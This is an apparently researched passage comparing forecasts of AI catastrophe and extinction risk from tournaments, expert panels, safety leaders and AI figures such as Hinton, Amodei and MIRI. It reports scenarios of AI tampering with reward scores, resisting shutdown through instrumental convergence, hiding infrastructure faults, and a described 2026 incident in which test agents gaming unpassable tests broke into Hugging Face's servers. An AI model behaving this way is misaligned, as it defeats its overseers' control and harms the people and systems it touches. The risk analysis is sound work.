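Each team had to summarise its arguments, including the best case for a higher and a lower estimate. The sceptics doubted extinction mainly on logistical grounds. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand people belong to uncontacted peoples. It argued that an AI system seeking resources or trying to avoid being switched off would gain very little by hunting them down. Another team expected an AGI to spare remote tribes, as it would raccoons, because neither would pose much of a threat to it. Sceptics also argued that several armed states would fight back while a hostile system was still trying to secure its mines and chip factories.

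This is a good reason to doubt deliberate extermination, but a much weaker reason to doubt a catastrophe, since killing a tenth of humanity does not require finding isolated tribes. The worried participants replied that extinction could be a side effect. A system set on preventing corrosion might remove oxygen from the atmosphere, and one that runs on heat-producing computers might cool the planet. In either case, isolated tribes would be no safer than anyone else. These examples are fanciful, and they assume a system with extraordinary powers, which many superforecasters doubted would exist this century.

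They had several reasons for that doubt. AI enthusiasts had promised human-level machines before and been wrong. Some specialists thought that larger versions of existing models would not be enough and that the field needed another breakthrough, which is hard to predict. One team expected criminals, protesters and rival states to attack AI systems so persistently that progress would slow or reverse. On the other side, teams pointed to how fast language models had improved and the chance that an AI system able to do AI research would improve itself.

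The participants also disagreed about whether AI systems would have a motive to harm people. A sceptical team saw none, and thought that if AI systems interfered in human affairs at all, they would rather control people than destroy them, because people could be useful. AI control of humanity would still count as disempowerment, so this argument is reassuring only about the outcomes covered by the tournament's questions. A worried team argued that a system rewarded by a numerical score would find it easier to tamper with the score than to earn it. People would then want to shut it down or reprogram it, and through instrumental convergence it would again have a reason to stop them, even if it bore them no ill will.

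Participants were similarly split over how people would behave. Some expected the danger to be plain enough that nobody would give AI control of critical systems, and expected regulation to deal with the rest. Others expected people to hand over control because it would be so much more efficient, and thought safety research was falling behind.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median AI specialist's rose from 2% to 6%. The difference between the groups shrank from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of it comes from disagreement about what AGI would do once it existed.

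### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. Even the most active participants mostly kept their views, although there was money on offer for persuading others.

The format may be partly to blame. McCluskey, quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few decisive ones, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. One person believed that AI could not understand cause and effect, and McCluskey made some headway with them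 by pointing to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous users, and having forgotten the question by the time the replies came.

A sceptical participant, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, agreed that the tournament was not designed for deep disagreements, but complained that it was the worried camp who had only a superficial grasp of machine learning. Both complaints may be accurate, but more time would probably not have brought agreement. The institute later ran a longer debate between sceptics and worried experts on AI alone, which also produced little convergence.

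Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation. Participants may have stuck to their views because, instead of weighing evidence methodically, they looked for evidence that confirmed those views when there was little danger of being proved wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

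The first of these findings has an innocent explanation, since someone who thinks the danger comes from machines that do not exist yet should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is harder to explain away, because participants could see other people's forecasts and had a financial incentive to predict them correctly. It may be due more to whom worried people associate with than to any reluctance to think.

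The scores for predicting others point in the same direction, with the best predictors in both groups giving lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI specialists had 0.24%, but that second group consisted of five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small set of people who had spent years discussing forecasts together. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well. These scores are not enough to conclude that the people who predicted others less well are wrong about extinction.

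Scott Alexander, the writer of Astral Codex Ten, wondered whether he should defer to the tournament. He lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction from AI only from 33% to between 20% and 25%, partly because McCluskey's description of the debates persuaded him that the sceptics' arguments were weak. Many participants presumably also found the other side's arguments weak.

### The first questions to resolve

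By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known, on subjects including AI, renewable energy, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at roughly the 3rd percentile.

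Participants in the tournament underestimated AI progress. The institute looked at four results. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for knowledge of many subjects, and QuALITY for understanding long texts. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
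|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the specialists gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended on how fast the same kind of model would improve, so together they are probably closer in weight to a single result than to four independent ones, which would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. The evidence still favours the specialists, as did an earlier result on training costs. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but a leak in 2023 put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

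The specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, the experts' median forecast was 60 times the amount captured, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate. This may help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

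Assuming that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue, did at least as well as the typical participant. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat extrapolating current trends.

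### Whether a good record carries over

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. Forecasters' accuracy therefore gives little reason to favour either the more worried or the less worried view of 2100. Among members of the public, the more accurate did tend to give lower risks, but this may only mean that people who answer carelessly give both bad forecasts and high percentages.

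With 38 questions, many of them not about AI, the lack of a pattern isn't strong evidence that none exists. Even a clear pattern would have been hard to interpret. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, where it is usually right to assume that the world will go on much as before. Forecasters who assume this will look good until an unprecedented catastrophe happens, if one ever does. The assumption isn't necessarily wrong, because most predicted catastrophes do not happen, but we can't tell from the forecasters' record when to abandon it.

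The superforecasters' misses on AI progress weaken their low risk estimates, but by their own account not by much, since even the certainty of AGI by 2070 would have raised their median for extinction only to 1%. The institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most did not want to change their answers. But the assumption of AGI "by 2070" may hide part of the problem, because an early arrival raises the risk, as it does for Carlsmith's premises. A superforecaster who had pictured AGI in 2065 would have good reason to go above 1% if it came in 2030.

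In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the tournament's small probabilities could be too high or too low. Members of the public had given far lower risks of extinction when they answered in odds. A member of the institute's staff thought that tournament participants would be less affected by the answer format, the experts because they already had settled views and the superforecasters because they are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it on them.

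Distinguishing a 3% risk from a 0.4% risk would also take many cases. In a hundred comparable cases, a true risk of 3% would produce about three events, and one of 0.4% would probably produce none.

The next questions resolve in 2030. One that should be informative about the speed of progress is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The extinction forecasts will never be settled in that way. Humanity's survival to 2100 would barely favor the superforecasters' forecast over the AI specialists', because survival is only about 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' figure.

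## Two expert panels of 2025 and 2026

The forecasts from the 2022 tournament predate ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions about once a month from June 2025 until 2028. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 at 1% or less. In late 2025, another group of experts took part in a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds, covering almost the same years. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones at about 17%. The two research teams meant very different things by "catastrophe", which accounts for much of the gap.

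### Who sits on LEAP

LEAP began with 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to match the American population.

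The institute prefers questions whose answers it can check later, such as how well AI models will score on a particular test by the end of 2026. It hopes to find out which panellists forecast well and then see what those panellists believe about everything else. Panellists also explain their answers, and their explanations ran to 1.7 million words in the first three waves.

In those waves, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts made up only about half of the variation in the forecasts. The rest was each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the panellists all agreed.

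The experts' professions made little difference to their answers about AI progress. The institute compared the four groups and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. The answers did not clearly show economists' reputed scepticism about AI or company employees' reputed enthusiasm for it.

### Slow and rapid progress

In the ninth wave, the institute asked panellists for the probability that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, using the usual threshold of a tenth of humanity dying within five years. They answered separately for the slow scenario, in which AI is still only an assistant in 2030, and the rapid scenario, in which AI by then is at least as good as the best humans at mental and physical work.

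| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sums this up as a fivefold increase in risk. That figure is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. One likely reason is that the scenarios describe only the years up to 2030. A world with slow progress until then may still have very capable AI by 2050, which would narrow the difference in risk between the scenarios.

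Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that speed matters because faster progress would give governments and societies less time to adapt. Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk to a fifth, because a world in which AI advances rapidly may differ in other ways. For example, companies and countries may be competing harder, and a slowdown might leave that competition in place.

The experts also estimated the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause. The median was 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each panellist, and the median share was about two thirds in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the main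 dangers that do not involve AI to be substantial.

This affects how much of the 10% is about misaligned AI. A forecaster who thinks AI will be involved in everything may be counting a war in which both sides use AI to choose targets, or a pandemic that a terrorist started with a chatbot's help. The institute asked about catastrophes that AI "directly" causes, but panellists had to decide for themselves what counted as direct.

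### The chance of rapid progress

In an early wave, experts seemed to give the rapid scenario a 23% chance. In that wave's version, AI by 2030 writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The average answer for the slow scenario was 28%, which leaves about half for a moderate scenario.

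Readers of the institute's announcement noticed that the first report had misinterpreted these numbers. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario was the closest to reality. A scenario can be the closest of three without coming true. A predicted share of votes is also not a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report in November 2025. It now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

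The correction's effect depends on how the panellists reasoned. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 5% = 24.6%, which is close to her probability. But if she answers with the most likely result, she will write 5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panellists' estimates of the chance that more than half of LEAP would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. AGI was defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance and, if it does occur, a 25% chance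 of occurring by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039.

The rapid scenario sets no limit on cost, but in most other respects it is at least as demanding as this definition of AGI. It would be strange to give the full rapid scenario a 23% chance by 2030 but AGI only a 20% chance by 2039. So the panel probably thinks the full scenario's chance is well below 23%, and the original wording made the experts sound as if they expected faster progress than they did.

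The institute has also published catastrophe forecasts from the ninth wave with no stated condition on progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a dashboard of risk forecasts by language models, gives the experts' figures as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. For 2050, that is between the medians of the 2022 tournament's superforecasters (0.73%) and its AI specialists (5%). One would get almost exactly the same results by giving the rapid scenario a weight of 25% and the slow one the rest:

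By 2030: 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.08% = 0.31%

By 2050: 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%

This calculation is not evidence that the experts think rapid progress is 25% likely, because medians need not combine in this way and the calculation leaves out the moderate scenario, which presumably carries a risk in between. But it does show how a different view of AI progress would change the 2050 figure. The figure would be 4% with a 75% weight on rapid progress, and 5% if rapid progress were certain.

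Rapid progress may deserve more weight than the panel gave it. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of fifteen problems, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds, but the panel's forecast was still about five years too late.

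In a second case, in the spring of 2026, the experts forecast how long a software task AI models would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model could already complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Other forecasters made the same mistake. Todd found that those who erred in the other direction were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they erred only a little. LEAP's members have begun to adjust. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely have the impact of a "technology of the century", like electricity, by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%. But even if the panel were fully convinced of the rapid scenario, its estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2050 would rise only from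 2% to 5%. Someone who thinks the true risk is 30% must disagree with the typical panellist about what very capable AI would do, as well as about when it will arrive.

### Smaller disasters

The same panellists gave far higher probabilities for smaller disasters. For a harm event by 2050, meaning at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Although the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave much lower probabilities of catastrophe than the AI specialists did, here they gave a higher figure than the experts, and they seem to expect AI to do serious harm.

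Experts and superforecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or infrastructure errors, followed by military systems that are autonomous or use AI. Transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon came next. Misalignment is not a separate item on this list, but it could cause several of the items. For example, if an agent hid faults in a power grid to protect its score, that would count as an infrastructure error.

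Assuming the event happens at all, both groups gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. For the experts, this implies roughly a 16% chance of a harm event by 2031 (62% × 25%). The figure is approximate because panellists who think an event likely may also expect it sooner, in which case the product of the medians would differ from the median of the individual products.

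Such an event would bring in protective rules, as some panellists hope, only if governments were willing to act. The institute asked about this separately. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected a later restriction argued that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

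On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models. The order shows that a government can intervene quickly, but it less clearly supports the hope for protective rules. It was an export control, which limits who may use a model but does not change the model.

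The death count also leaves out political harm. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of a group of eight large democracies that includes the United States, Germany, Japan and India will become authoritarian by 2040. Panellists with higher forecasts argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. A turn to authoritarianism could be lasting and terrible yet fall far short of the institute's threshold for a catastrophe.

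In the tenth wave, in June and July 2026, the institute asked about AI's benefits under the same scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow, but only 500,000 if it is rapid. If that gap opened steadily from 2026, rapid progress would save about 14 million lives by 2050. It would also raise the chance of a catastrophe over the same period by four percentage points, which amounts to 32 million expected deaths if a catastrophe killed 800 million people. This comparison does not settle whether rapid progress would be worth the risk, because it counts only three diseases, and the experts also expected Americans born in 2100 to live ten years longer under rapid progress than under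 slow progress.

### How the Delphi study worked

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues set out to rank the dangers of AI rather than estimate one overall risk. The core team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts in 37 countries. They used a list of 24 risks from an MIT catalogue that groups more than 1,700 documented risks. The list runs from toxic content and loss of privacy to weapons and misaligned AI.

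The experts answered in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Before the second and third rounds, the organisers showed them how the others had answered, the anonymous reasons given, and a summary by a language model. The experts could then revise their answers. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds.

For each risk in which they claimed expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the following five years. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

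| Average probability of catastrophic harm by late 2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The row about conflicting goals is the closest any survey so far comes to estimating the chance of a disaster from misalignment. The experts saw a definition that named reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation as possible causes. For this risk, Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations lowered the probability by eight percentage points to 9%, so the business-as-usual figure is about 17%.

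The higher figure for dangerous capabilities covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from criminals, misaligned systems or some other failure. The two risks therefore overlap heavily. If a misaligned system hacked into a country's banks, an expert could count the event under either heading. The 4.5-point difference between 21.5% and 17% is therefore not an estimate of the risk from misuse.

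The experts who rated misalignment gave very different reasons. One expected that by 2030 AI models would complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, enough for a misaligned agent to mount a long attack on critical infrastructure. Another expected many narrow agents with slightly wrong goals within five years, and therefore many moderate losses instead of one huge one. The summary the organisers circulated mentioned a third view, that AI has no goals of its own and only reflects human values. One expert objected that this view defined agency too narrowly, because a programming agent that deletes part of a company's live database while working through its own checklist is, in the relevant sense, pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the company wants.

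After three rounds, the experts still disagreed about the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed most over how many points to put on "catastrophic", and that misalignment was among the risks with more disagreement because there is no record of past cases to start from.

### What counted as catastrophic

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years under business as usual. This result is less surprising given how broadly catastrophic harm was defined in the scale, which the research group MIT FutureTech has published in full. Harm was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or caused a financial loss of more than $100 billion. A total surveillance state, a global loss of privacy or a worldwide breakdown of trust in facts also qualified. If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts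 had to rate it by the most severe one.

A loss of $100 billion would be very serious, but Hurricane Katrina alone cost more. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after experts who tested the questionnaire pointed out that some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year.

That history suggests ordinary losses could count if they add up, and the question's wording allows it. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 even if AI progress is slow. Five years at that rate would total $125 billion. AI is not responsible for all of it, but an expert who added up five years of AI-assisted fraud around the world could reach the catastrophic level without imagining any single disaster.

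The ranking is more evidence that financial and intangible harm accounted for much of the estimated risk. Even with pragmatic mitigations, environmental harm from AI had a 12% chance of being catastrophic, as high as weapons and cyberattacks, and unemployment and inequality had an 11% chance. Data centres and job losses seem unlikely to kill a million people by 2030, but they could plausibly cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries on their scale may not be equivalent, and that a lasting authoritarian regime might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million.

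The format may also have raised the numbers. People who divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in each, which would help explain why no risk on the list, not even toxic content, fell below 5% with mitigations. This effect is less certain, because a similar format seems to have lowered the answers in the AI Impacts survey.

Saeri and colleagues also report averages, whereas LEAP reports medians. Because experts disagreed so much about the worst outcomes, a few very high answers may have raised the average, and the median for misalignment could well be much lower than 17%.

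The mitigations roughly halved the experts' estimates of the risk from misalignment, but this result is hard to interpret because the organisers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short. They accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies. One expert who thought that mitigations could prevent a catastrophe attributed much of the benefit to slower AI progress and to rules that force companies to tighten their own security. Some governments would not consider such measures cost-effective.

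### Why the 24 figures do not add up to one

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining the estimates for these eighteen risks, because the categories overlap and the scenarios behind them may interact. Adding risks of at least 10% each would give at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. Treating them as independent, at 10% each, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

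The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the 24 headings overlap. The agents were trying to pass tests that they could not pass honestly, which is misalignment, and they were able to break into a company's servers, which is a dangerous capability. Hundreds of them worked together, which falls under a third heading, risks from interacting agents. Someone who thinks OpenAI rushed its testing could also count the attack under competition between developers. A single, much worse catastrophe of the same kind could therefore contribute to four of the figures.

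If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%, but if they hardly overlapped, at least one would be close to certain. The experts were not asked for an overall estimate, so it is unknown where in this range theirs would fall. Different experts also rated different risks, with 34 to 163 rating each one.

Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, argued that people would find a 10% risk of catastrophe intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. That is surely true if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less obvious if it is a $100 billion loss spread over five years and many countries. The study does not separate these two outcomes.

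### Who joined the Delphi panel

Everyone on the Delphi panel worked on the dangers of AI in some way, unlike most of the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed. To qualify, panellists needed either two years in a relevant job, such as AI governance or safety, or three substantial research contributions on the subject. The organisers invited 826 people, drawn from their own database and other participants' recommendations, and 163 took part. The other 109 or so panellists, about 40% of the total, came through professional networks or put themselves forward on a public form.

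Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for a study of AI risks are probably more worried about them than the average expert. They add that experts may be especially worried about their own specialities, which were the only subjects they rated. The 17% for misalignment therefore comes from people who chose to work on AI risk, volunteered for the study and named misalignment as one of their areas. Saeri and colleagues also point out that their panellists have no proven record as forecasters. They preferred specialists because general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart.

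The panel represented more than one school of thought, however. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists risk managers from banks and other large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, government policymakers and academics. Only nine people came from leading AI companies. All the experts chose up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but no more than 27% of the experts chose any one risk. Many panellists are also listed as authors of the study, but Saeri and colleagues say that nobody with a competing interest took part in its design or analysis. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design.

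### The two panels side by side

| Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity (LEAP, median) | 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (LEAP, medians multiplied) | 2031 | about 16% |
| Catastrophic harm from misaligned AI (Delphi, average) | late 2030 | about 17%, or 9% with mitigations |
| Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities (Delphi, average) | late 2030 | 21.5%, or 12% with mitigations |

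The effect of the threshold is clearest within LEAP, because the same people answered both questions. They put the probability of a harm event at about 16% and that of a global catastrophe at 0.3%, about 50 times lower. Assuming slow instead of rapid progress lowers the catastrophe estimate by a factor of twelve for 2030 and five for 2050. Over these periods, the definition of the outcome therefore changes the estimate more than the assumed speed of AI progress does.

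The same expert could have given both panels' answers, because the panels defined catastrophe differently. Suppose she thinks there is a 15% chance that by 2030 an AI agent handling payments for several large banks will corrupt their records and cost the world $120 billion, without killing anyone. On the Delphi panel, she would put 15 points on "catastrophic". On LEAP, she would count this as a harm event but could still give 0.3% for a global catastrophe, which would require over 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues likewise attribute the 2022 tournament's low figures for 2030 to its far stricter definition.

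Some of the gap remains after allowing for this. LEAP's 16% covers harm from AI by any route, and 50 deaths are enough to count. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% to dangerous capabilities alone, although its threshold was 1 million deaths. The Delphi panel's wider definition of harm, use of averages and recruitment could each explain part of the remaining gap. Neither team put the other's question to its own panel, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

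Both panels answered before the summer's incidents. LEAP's ninth wave closed four weeks before OpenAI started the tests in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the Delphi experts had finished the previous November.

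## Numbers given by safety specialists and company insiders

People who work full time on preventing AI catastrophes give much higher numbers than most AI researchers and forecasters. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The lowest answer, 5%, matched the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers.

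The safety leaders also disagreed widely among themselves. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher numbers, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so the expected date accounted for about 6% of the variation.

The question did not mention AI. Most respondents presumably had it in mind, but one wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One would not count a future in which people deliberately hand control to AI successors that keep many human values. Another put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but not necessarily bad. The 25% is therefore at best an upper limit on the typical respondent's estimate of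 the risk from misaligned AI.

When the organisers asked where more effort should go, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents wanted slightly less work on takeover by misaligned AI. The question was about changes to current efforts, and misalignment already gets much of the attention, so this doesn't show that they consider it a small problem. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment.

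One critic complained that the organisers had invited people who already largely agreed, given them essays by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. He guessed that this circle represents about 30% of thinking on the subject. One of the organisers accepted that the summit selected for people concerned about existential risk, but thought that many had answered the survey before reading the essays. The selection is the more serious problem. Hardly anyone who puts the risk at 0.1% will make a career of working on it, so a survey of safety leaders was always likely to produce a high estimate.

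### Hinton, Amodei and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Geoffrey Hinton usually puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. He repeated the range on CNN in August 2026 but added that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, agrees that such figures are guesses but thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton's estimates have varied. He once suggested a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 he put the "existential threat" at more than 50%. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% for human extinction was "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

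His reason, which has been steadier, is that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in a Toronto lecture hall this November he compared the task to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. This is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't support 10% over 1% or 60%.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He set no time limit and did not define the outcome. The figure probably covers much more than misalignment, because his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* discusses five dangers: AI systems acting on their own, terrorists, dictators, mass unemployment and the side effects of very rapid change. He also writes that "our odds are good" if people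 act carefully, which is compatible with a 25% chance of disaster.

Amodei rejects the view that training must produce systems that seek power, because he thinks it assumes that a model pursues a single goal with complete consistency. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from pre-training text, and that post-training mostly selects among these. But a model can still misbehave without reasoning that it should seek power. It might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game and must eliminate the other players to win. Amodei thinks that some such strange behaviours will be persistent and destructive, and that they will become an existential danger once the systems are capable enough.

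The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, takes the position that Amodei rejects. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives its research leadership's estimate of the chance of human extinction as more than 90%, assuming that governments do not respond soon and aggressively. It argues that AI will not stop at human ability, because computers are faster than brains and easier to enlarge and redesign. It also argues that a system must keep pursuing a goal despite obstacles to carry out long projects in a changing world, as a chess program keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. MIRI expects training to instil the wrong goals, much as evolution selected people for having descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat that now often harms them. Instrumental convergence would then set a superintelligence against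 people, and developers would have to get its goal right on the first attempt that matters, because nobody would survive a failure to try again.

Amodei replies that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often such clean stories turn out to be wrong. The evidence from current models favours him, since they do not behave much like single-minded chess programs. But MIRI claims that the worst problems will not appear until systems are too capable to correct, so good behaviour in current models would not refute its argument. This makes the argument hard to test, and so a poor basis for being 90% sure. It also relies on a strong version of instrumental convergence, which Thorstad and others doubt.

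Quoting the 90% without its condition makes MIRI sound more fatalistic than it is. Suppose someone accepts the 90%, thinks there is an even chance that governments will halt the most dangerous work, and puts the risk at 10% if they do. Their overall estimate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. MIRI published the number partly to argue for such a halt.

### Two days in September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and posted his reasons on X. He had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no percentage. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's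 staff had not taken in what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but raced anyway because they expected every rival to be less responsible.

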